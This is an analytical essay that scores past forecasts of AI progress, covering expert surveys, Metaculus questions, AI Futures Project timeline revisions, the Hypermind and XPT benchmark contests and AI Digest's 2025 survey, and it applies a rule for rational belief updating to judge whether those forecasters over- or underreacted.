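By 2023, only the top row could show errors in both directions, and none of its 11 milestones arrived early. All six early arrivals had a median of 2026, and in 2023 a milestone with that median could only be early or still open. So the even split between early and late came from combining a group where Alexander could observe both kinds of error with a group where Alexander could observe only early arrivals.

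The early and overdue milestones also differ in subject matter. Five of the six early milestones involved language or code, such as transcribing speech and writing simple Python programs. Three of the six overdue ones were video games, and the others were laundry, phone banking and translation. This looks more like two opposite biases than no bias, but with so few milestones it could also be luck.

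Alexander's grading is uncertain. He marks speech transcription and turning a video into a 3D model as achieved in his table for the 2016 survey, but not in his table for a later survey. Under the stricter grading, only four milestones were early.

He also checked the researchers' 80% intervals, which he calls 90% intervals. Only one outcome had fallen outside them. The researchers had been 90% sure that AI would have beaten the best human players of *Angry Birds* by then, and it hadn't. On this evidence, the 2016 intervals were wide enough.

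The results from 2022 were much worse. Grace repeated the survey that summer with the same wording, and by 2023 AI had reached nine of the milestones, all before their medians. That alone isn't evidence of bias, because every median was 2024 or later, so no milestone could yet be late. The spread is more informative, because eight of the nine had arrived before the year by which the researchers had given them a 10% chance of arriving. If the forecasts were calibrated, we would expect only about three of 32 milestones to arrive that early, even once all of them had resolved.

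Those eight misses were far from independent, though. ChatGPT, released about three months after the survey ended, met five of the nine milestones, which the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years. Another three had already been met before the survey. For example, a program had beaten a World Series of Poker champion in 2019, yet the median answer for that milestone was 2027. These three misses were errors about the present, not a result of too narrow a view of the future, and a wider interval would only have hidden them.

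Alexander suspects that many respondents were choosing a number of years that sounded reasonable. "About six years" is a natural answer in any year for a task that seems hard but not hopeless. Between the two surveys, the median forecast for the typical milestone moved three years later, half as far as it would have moved if respondents had kept it the same number of years away. The 2016 answers also support this suspicion, since 15 of the 32 medians were exactly ten years away. If respondents did forecast this way, good results would depend a lot on when the breakthroughs happened to come.

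AI seems to have reached at least one of the remote milestones by late 2026. The median forecast for proving theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal was 2066 in the 2016 survey and 2037 in the 2022 survey. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* (November 2026) that Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The proof exists in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. If it holds up, the 2016 median was about forty years too late, although it is debatable whether AI met the milestone alone, since the proof has a human co-author. The Putnam, an undergraduate contest with a 2016 median of 2051, would presumably be easier.

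Nine of the open milestones have a median of 2026, including running five kilometres faster than the best humans, assembling any Lego set and writing a song that passes for one by Taylor Swift. After 2026 ends, judges could say whether the 2016 median was too early or too late for 28 of the 32 milestones, compared with 17 in 2023.

### How the open dates have moved

The only evidence so far about the accuracy of HLMI forecasts is how people have revised their dates. AI Impacts has asked when machines could do every *task*, which is HLMI, and also when machines could be built to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people.

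| Year of answers | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The last row comes from a Portfolio.hu report on the results AI Impacts published in September 2026. The report gives the 2022 HLMI date as 2059 instead of 2060.

An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so the forecast dates for automating all tasks and all occupations should be close. Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date for occupations to the need for economic deployment as well as capability. But the question is about when machines *could be built* for every occupation, so slow adoption shouldn't count. The gap seems to be mostly a framing effect, in which the wording of a question changes the answer.

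The framing of a question affects how forecasts change over time as well as the dates they give. Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI date moved one year earlier, while the occupation date moved 26 years later. Since 2022, the HLMI date has moved 18 years earlier and the occupation date 66 years earlier. Because both moved in the same direction, it is fairly clear that forecasts have shifted earlier since 2022, but the size of the shift is uncertain.

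*Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?* (Grilo, 2025) quotes an analysis by Tom Adamczewski, who found that people report the HLMI dates far more often than the later occupation dates. Adamczewski combined the two questions from the surveys up to 2023. His median expert gives full automation a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. A quarter of the experts put the chance by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%.

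Forecasters outside the research community also moved their dates earlier, but less smoothly. Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, has two long-running questions about general AI. Alexander describes how the estimate changed for the easier one, which requires an AI to pass a university entrance exam and play video games, among other things. The estimate began at 2055 and moved to 2033 after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. It then moved later again, until April 2022, when it moved much earlier after Google published a paper on its language model PaLM. ChatGPT and GPT-4 hardly affected it. Some users said PaLM had confirmed that larger models would keep improving, while others thought the community had been slow to notice.

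In 2020, Metaculus forecasters expected AGI to be 50 years away. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that by February 2026 they gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, and that both dates had moved two years later over the previous year. Metaculus's definition of AGI includes robotic skills but not the ability to carry out long projects, so a system could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel uses a more demanding definition, which may explain part of the gap between Metaculus's 2033 and the panel's conditional median of 2050.

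Forecasts based on models have also changed. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need and when someone could afford it. Her median forecast was 2052, and two years later she changed it to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* now calls the original conclusion twenty years too late. That judgment compares her forecast with newer ones, because human-level AI hasn't arrived yet, so if current forecasters share an error, the comparison will be wrong too.

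### Later, then earlier again

Members of the AI Futures Project have revised their dates more often, and explained their reasons more fully, than most forecasters. Eli Lifland's median forecast for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2032 in December 2024 and 2031 in April 2025. It moved to 2033 in July 2025, after corrections to the project's model and evidence that AI tools were slowing programmers down, and to 2035 by November.

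The trend then reversed when the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the medians for the "automated coder", which could replace a company's programmers, about a year and a half earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo's median went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had concluded that METR's time horizon was doubling about every four months, rather than every five and a half. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him.

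In August 2026 the forecast dates barely moved, but Kokotajlo became slightly more certain of his because three methods of extrapolation, based on time horizons, revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers, gave similar dates. This was a modest reason at best, since he had guessed the inputs to all three, and the AI Futures Project acknowledges that its members may have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views. Lifland and Brendan Halstead, another member, both made their dates later to allow for mistakes in the model that they hadn't thought of. An unknown mistake could just as well make the model's dates too late, so this adjustment partly shifted the centre of their forecasts, and it protected them only against dates that were too early.

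METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice its historical rate, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) convert these estimates into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher", which could replace a company's entire human research staff, to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it even odds of arriving before 2029.

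That speed-up forecast is one of the few here that anyone can score, and it missed badly, although the outcome is itself an estimate. METR said it would not be surprised if the true pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. At the bottom of that range, AI's contribution would be a speed-up of only about 1.2.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz argues that many people who suddenly revised their dates after METR's report should have done so earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their own acceleration for months. He also worries that some are now overreacting, and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below half.

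### How much a forecast should move

Forecasters need to revise their dates in response to news, but there is a limit to how much a rational forecaster should move. Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin derive it in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021). They show that, on average, the squared changes in a person's probability should equal the fall in that person's uncertainty.

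For a yes-or-no event with probability *p*, they measure uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*). This is largest at 50%, where it equals 0.25, and zero at 0% and 100%. If *p*₁ is today's probability and *p*₂ is tomorrow's, the rule is

E[(*p*₂ − *p*₁)²] = *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) − E[*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

where E means the average over everything that the forecaster thinks might happen. The proof takes one step. A rational forecaster can't expect to move in a particular direction, because anyone who expected to be higher tomorrow should move up today. The average of *p*₂ is therefore *p*₁, and both sides reduce to E[*p*₂²] − *p*₁².

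Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2030. A new model is due next month. She thinks it has a one-in-three chance of being impressive, which would raise her probability to 60%, and a two-in-three chance of disappointing, which would lower her probability to 15%. The weighted average of these two probabilities is 30%, which matches her current forecast, as it should.

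| | Impressive model | Disappointing model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of this result | 1/3 | 2/3 | |
| New probability | 60% | 15% | 30% |
| Squared movement | 0.090 | 0.0225 | 0.045 |
| Uncertainty afterwards | 0.240 | 0.1275 | 0.165 |

Her uncertainty falls from 0.21 to 0.165 on average, and this drop of 0.045 matches the average squared movement. An impressive model would still make her less certain, because 60% is closer to even odds than 30% is. When a reader asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of data should narrow its forecast, it replied that uncertainty should fall on average but could easily rise if the date slips.

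Suppose a forecaster moves her probability from 30% to 60%, back to 30%, up to 60% and back to 30% again. Her squared movements add up to 0.36, but she is exactly as uncertain as when she started. Even learning the answer for sure would justify only 0.21 on average. Back-and-forth movement on this scale suggests that she is overreacting to each piece of news.

Slow drift produces the opposite pattern. If the forecaster moves from 50% to 80% in six steps of five points, her squared movements total only 0.015, while her uncertainty falls by 0.09. This gap is a sign of underreaction, as when someone accepts each piece of evidence only in part and has to keep catching up. Her central estimate was biased throughout, and she could have predicted the direction of her next revision from the last few.

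A single move from 50% to any other probability always gives equal movement and reduction in uncertainty, so the test can't reveal bias in a forecaster who starts at 50% and revises once. This applies to Kokotajlo's 50% forecast of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. More generally, the two quantities should be equal only on average, and they can differ by luck in the history of a single forecast. Augenblick and Rabin apply the test to large collections of forecasts.

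### Testing the AI dates

The same rule applies to dates if we replace the probability with the mean date and measure uncertainty by the variance. The expected squared movement in the mean then equals the expected fall in variance. The figures below are rough because published AI forecasts usually give medians, and some include a chance that the event never happens, which leaves the mean date undefined.

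The HLMI median moved by 1, 13 and 5 years, and the squares of these changes add up to 195. That is almost all the initial variance of a forecaster who began with a standard deviation of 14 years, so that forecaster should now be nearly certain of the date. A forecaster who began with a standard deviation of 30 years would need to have narrowed it only to about 27. Given how far apart Adamczewski's 20% and 80% dates are, the researchers' revisions don't look excessive.

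The Metaculus forecast moved more. By Alexander's account, users cut their forecast for the easier question by 20 years, raised it by 15, and then cut it to below its previous low. The squares of these changes add up to at least 850, so this much movement would be suspicious if the initial standard deviation were less than about 29 years. A single 20-year cut would have given 400. Alexander could find almost no reason for the 15-year rise, which makes overreaction to GPT-3 a plausible explanation.

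Lifland's reversals are small by this measure. From December 2024 to April 2026 his median moved by about 1, 2, 2 and 1.5 years. The squares of these changes add up to about 11, which is less than the variance of a forecast with a standard deviation of 3.4 years. Anyone who allows for decades of delay is far more uncertain than that. His changes of direction are therefore poor evidence of irrationality, even though some of them came from corrections to a model rather than from news about AI.

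Drift in one direction also needs careful interpretation, because each year that passes without the milestone is evidence about when it will arrive. Suppose someone thinks human-level AI has a 2.3% chance of arriving in any given year if it hasn't arrived already. Their median forecast is then 30 years away. If it hasn't arrived a year later, the median is still 30 years away, so the forecast date has moved back by a year. They can keep saying "30 years" for decades without any mistake in reasoning, as long as the 2.3% is right. The pattern that Armstrong and Sotala found, with dates clustering 15 to 25 years ahead in every era, therefore doesn't by itself show that the forecasters were irrational.

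Drift towards earlier dates is harder to explain without bias than drift towards later ones, since an uneventful year should push the date back. But only two of the HLMI median's revisions were substantial, and an unbiased forecaster would make two revisions in the same direction half the time. Metaculus and Cotra also moved their dates earlier, but this is weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because all of these forecasters were reacting to the same few language models.

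Another problem with the surveys is that their respondents change. Augenblick and Rabin's rule describes one person's beliefs over time, but only 45 of the 740 respondents in 2022 had also answered in 2016. The latest round drew on researchers who had published at six venues in 2023. Only 10% of those invited replied, and Portfolio.hu reports that staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less. Such changes can move the forecast date even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose one group of researchers expects HLMI 20 years sooner than the rest. If its share of the sample rose from 10% to 35%, the average date would move five years earlier, as much as the median did between 2023 and 2024.

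Averaging also hides changes in individual forecasts. If half the respondents overreact in one direction and half in the other, the combined date stays the same and appears to pass the test. A fair test would need the same people to give probabilities for the same event repeatedly. The AI Futures Project comes close, but it has changed its milestone from an automated coder to a superhuman AI researcher. Since August 2026, its forecasts have also assumed that progress goes as fast as technically feasible, an assumption some of its earlier forecasts did not make.

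## Scoring the benchmark forecasts made in 2021 and 2022

Forecasts of the best benchmark score on a fixed date avoid the censoring that makes milestone dates hard to grade. The score is known once the date arrives, and it can be above or below the forecast. The best-known of these forecasts from 2021 and 2022 concern two tests of language models. MATH contains problems from high-school mathematics contests, and MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) contains multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, some at the level of professional exams. Today's best models solve nearly every MATH problem, so the test no longer measures progress at the frontier, and MMLU scores have little room left to rise. Both tests were hard in 2021. Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Kelsey Piper note on their blog, Planned Obsolescence, that the best model solved about 7% of MATH when the test came out, while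 the computer science students who tried it solved between 40% and 90%.

### The Hypermind contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accurate probabilities. Entrants gave a probability distribution for the best published score on each of four benchmarks as of 30 June in each year from 2022 to 2025. The benchmarks were MATH, MMLU, a test of recognising actions in videos, and a test of *robustness*, in which a model has to classify small pictures subtly altered to fool it. Each benchmark's $5,000 prize pool, split among 60 to 70 people and four dates, came to about $20 per person per question.

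| Benchmark | Median forecast for June 2022 | Result | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | −37.6 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | −10.4 |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% | −2.3 |
| Robustness to altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% | +3.8 |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell above the crowd's 90% intervals, in the far upper tail. The other two results were towards the edges of the range the forecasters had taken seriously, but still within it. According to Planned Obsolescence, the forecasters had thought it extremely unlikely that any model would score above 20% on MATH.

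Steinhardt had expected even less progress than the crowd. He was surprised that its median forecast for 2025 was as high as 52%, and he wrote that a system solving more than half the problems would impress him. A model reached almost exactly that level three years earlier than the crowd had predicted, and the crowd's forecast for that date had been made only ten months before.

We can learn very little from the direction of these errors. Three of the four forecasts were too low, but a fair coin tossed four times has a 5 in 8 chance of landing on the same side at least three times. The mean error is −11.6 points, large enough to look like serious bias, but without MATH it is −3.0 points.

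Coverage is slightly more informative. A calibrated forecaster with four independent questions would see two or more results outside the 90% intervals about one time in 19. But MATH and MMLU both depend on language models. If we treat them as one question, the crowd missed one of three, which would happen to a calibrated forecaster about one time in four.

Counting hits and misses doesn't show how large the MATH miss was. Outcomes should occasionally fall just outside a 90% interval, but a score of 50% was so far outside that it is strong evidence against the stated distribution by itself. This holds even if the result is correlated with those on other questions.

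### A result on the last day

The 50.3% came from Minerva, a Google model trained on mathematical and scientific text. Google published the result on 30 June 2022, the day the question resolved, which Steinhardt understands to have been a coincidence. Before Minerva, the best score was still about 7%.

If Google had published a day later, the crowd's forecast of 12.7% would have been almost six points too high. Two of the four forecasts would then have been too low and two too high, and people would probably not have cited the contest as proof that forecasters underestimate AI. Google's result would instead have counted against the forecast of 21% for June 2023.

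Benchmark scores often move in jumps like this, and a single median can't describe them well. Suppose the crowd had kept 80% of its probability where it was and put the remaining 20% on a jump to around 50%. The median would have risen only slightly, and the forecast would have been reasonable whether Minerva came out on 30 June or 1 July. Moving the whole forecast up to 30% would have made it badly wrong in either case. On the MATH question for 2022, at least, lengthening the upper tail would have been better than shifting the whole forecast upward.

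When the forecasts were made, the evidence for including a jump in MATH scores was mixed. Researchers had tested only a few models on MATH, and scores had already jumped on LAMBADA, where a model must predict the last word of a passage. They rose from 7.3% in the original paper to 49% within a year. But MATH's creators had found that accuracy rose very slowly as models got larger, and they expected that real progress would need new algorithms. LAMBADA is also easier to pick out as a precedent in hindsight.

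### Whether the platform was to blame

Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution a forecaster could enter, and the limit varied from question to question. The software may therefore have caused some of the narrowness in the forecasts. Eli Lifland, who later joined the AI Futures Project, entered the contest and complained about this at the time. Looking back, he gave a 40% chance that wider limits would have brought the MMLU result inside his 90% interval. For MATH, he hadn't used all the width he was allowed. With complete freedom he would have put more weight on high scores, but he was 90% sure that Minerva's result would still have been above his 95th percentile.

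Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a team with a good track record and a particular interest in AI. They forecast the best MATH score for 2026, using a tool that didn't limit the width of their distribution. A score of 50.3% was at about their 75th percentile, so they gave about a one-in-four chance that the best model would score higher in 2026. An outcome at the 75th percentile is not unusual, but Minerva reached that score in 2022, four years before the forecast date. Because the best score to date can't fall, the team would presumably have placed 50.3% much further out in the tail of a forecast for 2022.

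The cap on width may explain part of the MMLU miss but hardly any of the MATH miss. Low pay doesn't explain it either, since Samotsvety charged a high hourly rate.

### The second round

In July 2022, Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023 after an hour-long exercise with his research group. His post *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* explains the reasoning, so readers can see how he treated the previous year's error.

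For MATH he tried several approaches. One was to extrapolate from the best score, which had risen by about 2.9 points a month since March 2021, a pace that would give 85% by June 2023. Progress on other benchmarks had usually slowed after a big early gain, so he assumed 60% of that pace and got 71%. Another approach was to list what Minerva's successors could improve. For example, Minerva produced many solutions to each problem and took the most common answer. A better way to choose among them seemed likely to add 8 points and might add 25. Adding up such improvements also gave about 71%. He then allowed a 12% chance of no significant progress, since a year might pass without anyone publishing a suitable model.

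He also listed his past underestimates as a reason to forecast higher. His first median was 71%, and he raised it to 73% because the Metaculus crowd forecast was 74%. His final 80% interval ran from 55% to 90%.

| Forecast made in July 2022 for June 2023 | MATH median | MMLU median |
|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt | 73% | 82% |
| Hypermind | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Result | 69.6% | 86.4% |

The MATH result was at Steinhardt's 41st percentile and the MMLU result at his 66th. He judged that the Metaculus crowd, whose forecasts were very similar, did slightly better than he did. Two questions are too few to establish that anyone is calibrated, but his intervals were wide and both results fell near the middle of them.

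Steinhardt's move from 71% to 73% took his median slightly further from the MATH result. The upward correction overshot by a small amount, although a rule about training data determined whether his forecast was too high or too low. OpenAI researchers set the record by training GPT-4 further on worked solutions. They reported a score about ten points higher with an improved way of choosing among solutions, but it didn't count because the training had used data that the rules excluded. If it had counted, the result would have been near Steinhardt's 70th percentile, and his median would again have been too low.

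Hypermind did reasonably well on MATH and badly on MMLU, where the result was far outside the crowd's distribution for the second year running. This time Steinhardt had pointed out the problem in advance. DeepMind's Chinchilla held the MMLU record at 67.5%, but Minerva was much better on the scientific subjects, and a model that matched the better of the two in each area would already have scored 74.2%. The crowd's median forecast for a year later was lower, at 72.5%. A careful forecaster could have seen at the time that this was too low, which makes it one of the clearest cases of a misplaced centre in these contests.

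Outsiders lacked some information, however. One regular contestant knew GPT-4's MMLU score months before the public did, and so did not forecast on that question. Unpublished results can only raise a record, so a forecaster who looks only at published scores will tend to start too low.

The crowds' later forecasts were not always too low. After a year in which everyone had been far too low, the last forecast for 2023 on Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* was too high. Its median was 76.3% and its lower quartile was 70.7%, so the actual 69.6% was in the bottom quarter of the distribution. On Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset*, the last median was 86.6%, almost exactly right. That forecast deserves little credit, because its quartiles were only 2.3 points apart, which suggests that most people had already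 seen GPT-4's score.

The longer-range forecasts were again too low. In July 2022 the Metaculus median for MATH in June 2025 was 88%. Metaculus' *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021) resolved at 94.8% on 1 January 2025, six months before that date. The best model was making fewer than half the mistakes the crowd expected, though the gap looks small because scores can't exceed 100%. The original Hypermind forecast for June 2025 was much worse, with a median of 52% and a range of roughly 40% to 60%.

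### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) to test whether people who disagree about catastrophic risks could persuade one another. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the 169 participants (80 superforecasters and 89 experts) went through four stages of forecasting and argument. They answered 172 questions, of which 38 had resolved by mid-2025.

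The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group assigned to four AI outcomes. QuALITY tests understanding of long texts. The last row is about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
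|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If we read each figure as the chance of a result at least that good, a calibrated forecaster's figures should average about 50% over many questions. All eight figures are below 50%, so both groups expected too little progress on all four outcomes.

A figure under 10% means that the outcome was above the group's 80% interval. This happened to the superforecasters on three of the four questions, but to the experts only on the Olympiad. One miss in four is about what we should expect from intervals of the right width. The experts' forecasts seem to have been centred somewhat too low, while the superforecasters' were centred further off, with intervals that weren't wide enough to make up for it.

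If the four outcomes were independent, a calibrated forecaster would get an average as low as the superforecasters' about one time in a thousand, and as low as the experts' about one time in 25. If one cause decided all four, the chances would be about one in ten for the superforecasters' average and one in four for the experts'. The superforecasters' result is therefore somewhere between strong evidence of poor calibration and mild bad luck, depending on how correlated the outcomes were, which nobody knows.

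Some of the superforecasters' error came from underestimating what models could already do. In the first stage, their 95th percentile for the MATH score in 2024 was 55%. Minerva reached 50% around the time they were submitting these forecasts. They raised their forecasts a lot by the final stage, and at least one participant cited the Hypermind contest as a warning not to underestimate progress. The final forecasts were still too low, even though that warning was available to everyone.

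Steinhardt had suspected as much in August 2023, before the MATH and MMLU questions resolved. He compared the XPT forecasts for 2024 with newer Metaculus forecasts, which gave a 50% chance that the MMLU score would be above the superforecasters' 95th percentile and a 30% chance that it would be above the experts'. On these questions, the experts did better despite having narrower intervals, measured from the median to the 95th percentile, because their medians were higher.

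### Errors in the other direction

The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, but the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters' median was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. These medians were too high by factors of 32 and 60, which are far larger proportional errors than any on the AI benchmarks.

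So these forecasters didn't underestimate technology in general. Anyone who had concluded from MATH that they did, and raised all their forecasts to compensate, would have made the climate forecasts worse. In both fields, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made the experts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. Perhaps AI experts understood language models better in 2022, or perhaps experts are simply hopeful about their own fields, and AI was the field where that hope turned out to be justified.

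The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Individual participants in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't beat the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly.

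Scores on MATH jumped with Minerva. An extrapolation made before Minerva would have been nearly flat, and Steinhardt calculated that a straight line drawn through Minerva's result would have given 85% for June 2023, over 15 points too high. Trend lines did well in the XPT as a whole, but that is a poor guide to how they do just before or just after a jump.

Forecasters also erred in both directions in *Forecasting AI Progress*, a Metaculus tournament that offered $50,000 in prizes between December 2020 and May 2023. Open Philanthropy (2023), which had commissioned the questions, analysed the 69 that had resolved clearly by June 2023. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated computing power and the number of AI papers. They may also have overestimated economic measures such as the value of technology companies.

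When Open Philanthropy pooled all the questions, these errors largely cancelled out. A standard test could not distinguish the percentiles of the outcomes from a flat histogram, so it gave no evidence of bias. However, more than half of the outcomes below the median forecast were also below the 10th percentile, whereas a calibrated forecaster would expect a fifth. If half of all outcomes were below the median, for instance, over a quarter would be below the 10th percentile instead of a tenth. With 69 questions, the test detects only gaps of about 16 percentage points or more, so it could miss intervals that were much too narrow at the bottom.

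The overestimates may also not concern AI progress at all. One of the computing questions was about a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of new papers over six months may depend on conference deadlines. Leaving those questions out strengthens the case for a consistent bias, but mainly because most of the remaining questions are about benchmarks.

Before the language-model surprises, there were weak signs of the opposite bias. Open Philanthropy cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus, which found inconclusive evidence that the crowd expected too much progress. Two years later, Metaculus rejected a claim that its performance on yes-or-no AI questions was close to chance. The average squared gap between its probabilities and the outcomes was 0.207, compared with 0.25 for someone who always says 50%. Metaculus also reported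 that it did better on questions with a numerical answer.

### Habit or surprise

The direction of the errors suggests that forecasts for language and mathematics benchmarks were biased. There are eight distinct outcomes: MATH and MMLU in both 2022 and 2023, and the four from the XPT. If we use Steinhardt's forecasts for 2023, seven of the eight results were above the median forecast. If the questions were independent, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about one time in 14.

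If Minerva had been a one-time surprise that forecasters then adjusted to, later forecasts should have been too high about as often as too low. The forecasts for 2023 roughly fit that pattern, but the XPT forecasts, which closed four months after Minerva, were too low on all four AI outcomes. A surprise also can't explain why superforecasters gave these outcomes less than half the probability that experts did, since both groups had access to the same news and could read each other's arguments.

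The eight outcomes, however, may contain very little independent evidence. If the errors on each pair of questions had a correlation of 0.5, the eight questions would be worth fewer than two independent ones. One likely common cause of error is underestimating how much companies will spend on training, which leads a forecaster to underestimate the score on every benchmark that larger models do well on. Planned Obsolescence reports that both XPT groups expected the most expensive training run in 2030 to cost only about $100–180 million, while Cotra and Piper expected one to pass $1 billion by 2025.

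As with the HLMI surveys, the remedy depends on whether forecasters habitually underestimate growth in spending or misjudged a single investment boom. A habit would make their next forecasts too low as well, but if they misjudged only one boom, they could overshoot by correcting for it, as the Metaculus crowd did on MATH in 2023.

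## Scoring the forecasts made for 2025 and 2026

If forecasters habitually expect too little progress, the forecasts they made after the surprises of 2022 should also be too low. The best test so far is a survey of forecasts for 2025, which AI Digest, a website that explains developments in AI, ran with the AI Futures Project. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that 421 people answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, and that most of the questions were about what a figure would be at the end of 2025. The organisers wrote the questions in advance and scored every one they could, so nobody could pick questions to suit a conclusion.

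The respondents were unusual, though. Most heard about the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or posts on X. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, far earlier than the researchers in AI Impacts' surveys did.

### Seven numbers for the end of 2025

Five of the questions were about benchmarks. The other two were about the combined *annualised revenue* (one month's revenue times twelve) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and the share of Americans who would tell the polling company Gallup that technology was the country's most important problem. Epoch AI published the results.

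| Question | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals that contained the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% of 149 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% of 146 |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% of 130 |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% of 127 |
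| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% of 132 |
| AI company revenue | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% of 111 |
| Public concern | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% of 111 |

On RE-Bench, 0 is the score of the code that the model starts with and 1 is the score of an expert's solution.

Most of the median forecasts for the benchmarks were close to the results, and only the Cybench forecast was far off. Four of the five results were above the median forecast, but two of them only slightly, and the SWE-bench Verified result was below it, so these forecasts show little sign of bias.

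The other two medians were much further off. Revenue was 1.9 times the median forecast, while the median forecast for public concern was 3.2 times the outcome. Although the error on public concern was proportionally larger, more of the intervals contained the outcome. Respondents were too sure about revenue, but they seem to have allowed for how little they knew about opinion polls. However, some of those intervals may have contained the public concern outcome of 0.625% just because they started near zero, not because respondents had thought hard about them.

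### Why 906 intervals are less evidence than they seem

The forecasters were asked for 80% intervals, and 77% of their intervals contained the outcome (702 of 906, calculated from the percentages). For the benchmarks alone, the figure was 81%. Both are very close to the target.

The 906 intervals test only seven outcomes. If everyone had given the same interval for revenue, its coverage would have been either 0% or 100%, however many people answered. If all 906 intervals were independent, the standard error of the overall coverage would be about 1.4 percentage points. Treating each question as one observation gives a standard error of about 4 points, which still assumes the seven outcomes are independent. Epoch AI notes that scores on the five benchmarks tend to rise together, perhaps because they all reflect the same underlying ability.

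Intervals were also optional, and respondents gave valid ones for only 37% of their answers. Those who gave intervals may have been better calibrated than the rest.

Some of the outcomes are uncertain too. Epoch AI first reported 66.3% for OSWorld and later changed it to 72.6%, which doubled the median forecast's error from 6.3 to 12.6 points. Its discussion of the benchmark still uses the old figure, and the 85.8% coverage may also be based on it. An update in July 2025 also altered most of OSWorld's tasks. The RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven problems and comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Nobody had tested two other leading models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and Epoch AI thinks one of them might have scored higher.

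### Wrong starting figures

Three of the misses arose partly because respondents started from figures that were wrong in the same direction as the forecasts.

The organisers told respondents that the best Cybench score was 35%, because they didn't know that a US government institute had measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. The median forecast was 62%, 27 points above the stated figure. The same increase from 45% would have given a forecast of 72% and halved the error. Epoch AI also found that some respondents expected companies to avoid reporting high scores on a hacking test because they would attract scrutiny.

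Some respondents based their forecasts for SWE-bench Verified on the 72% that OpenAI had announced for its new model o3. Binksmith and colleagues explain that this score counted the best of five attempts at each problem, which the survey's rules didn't allow. The best valid score in December was 62%.

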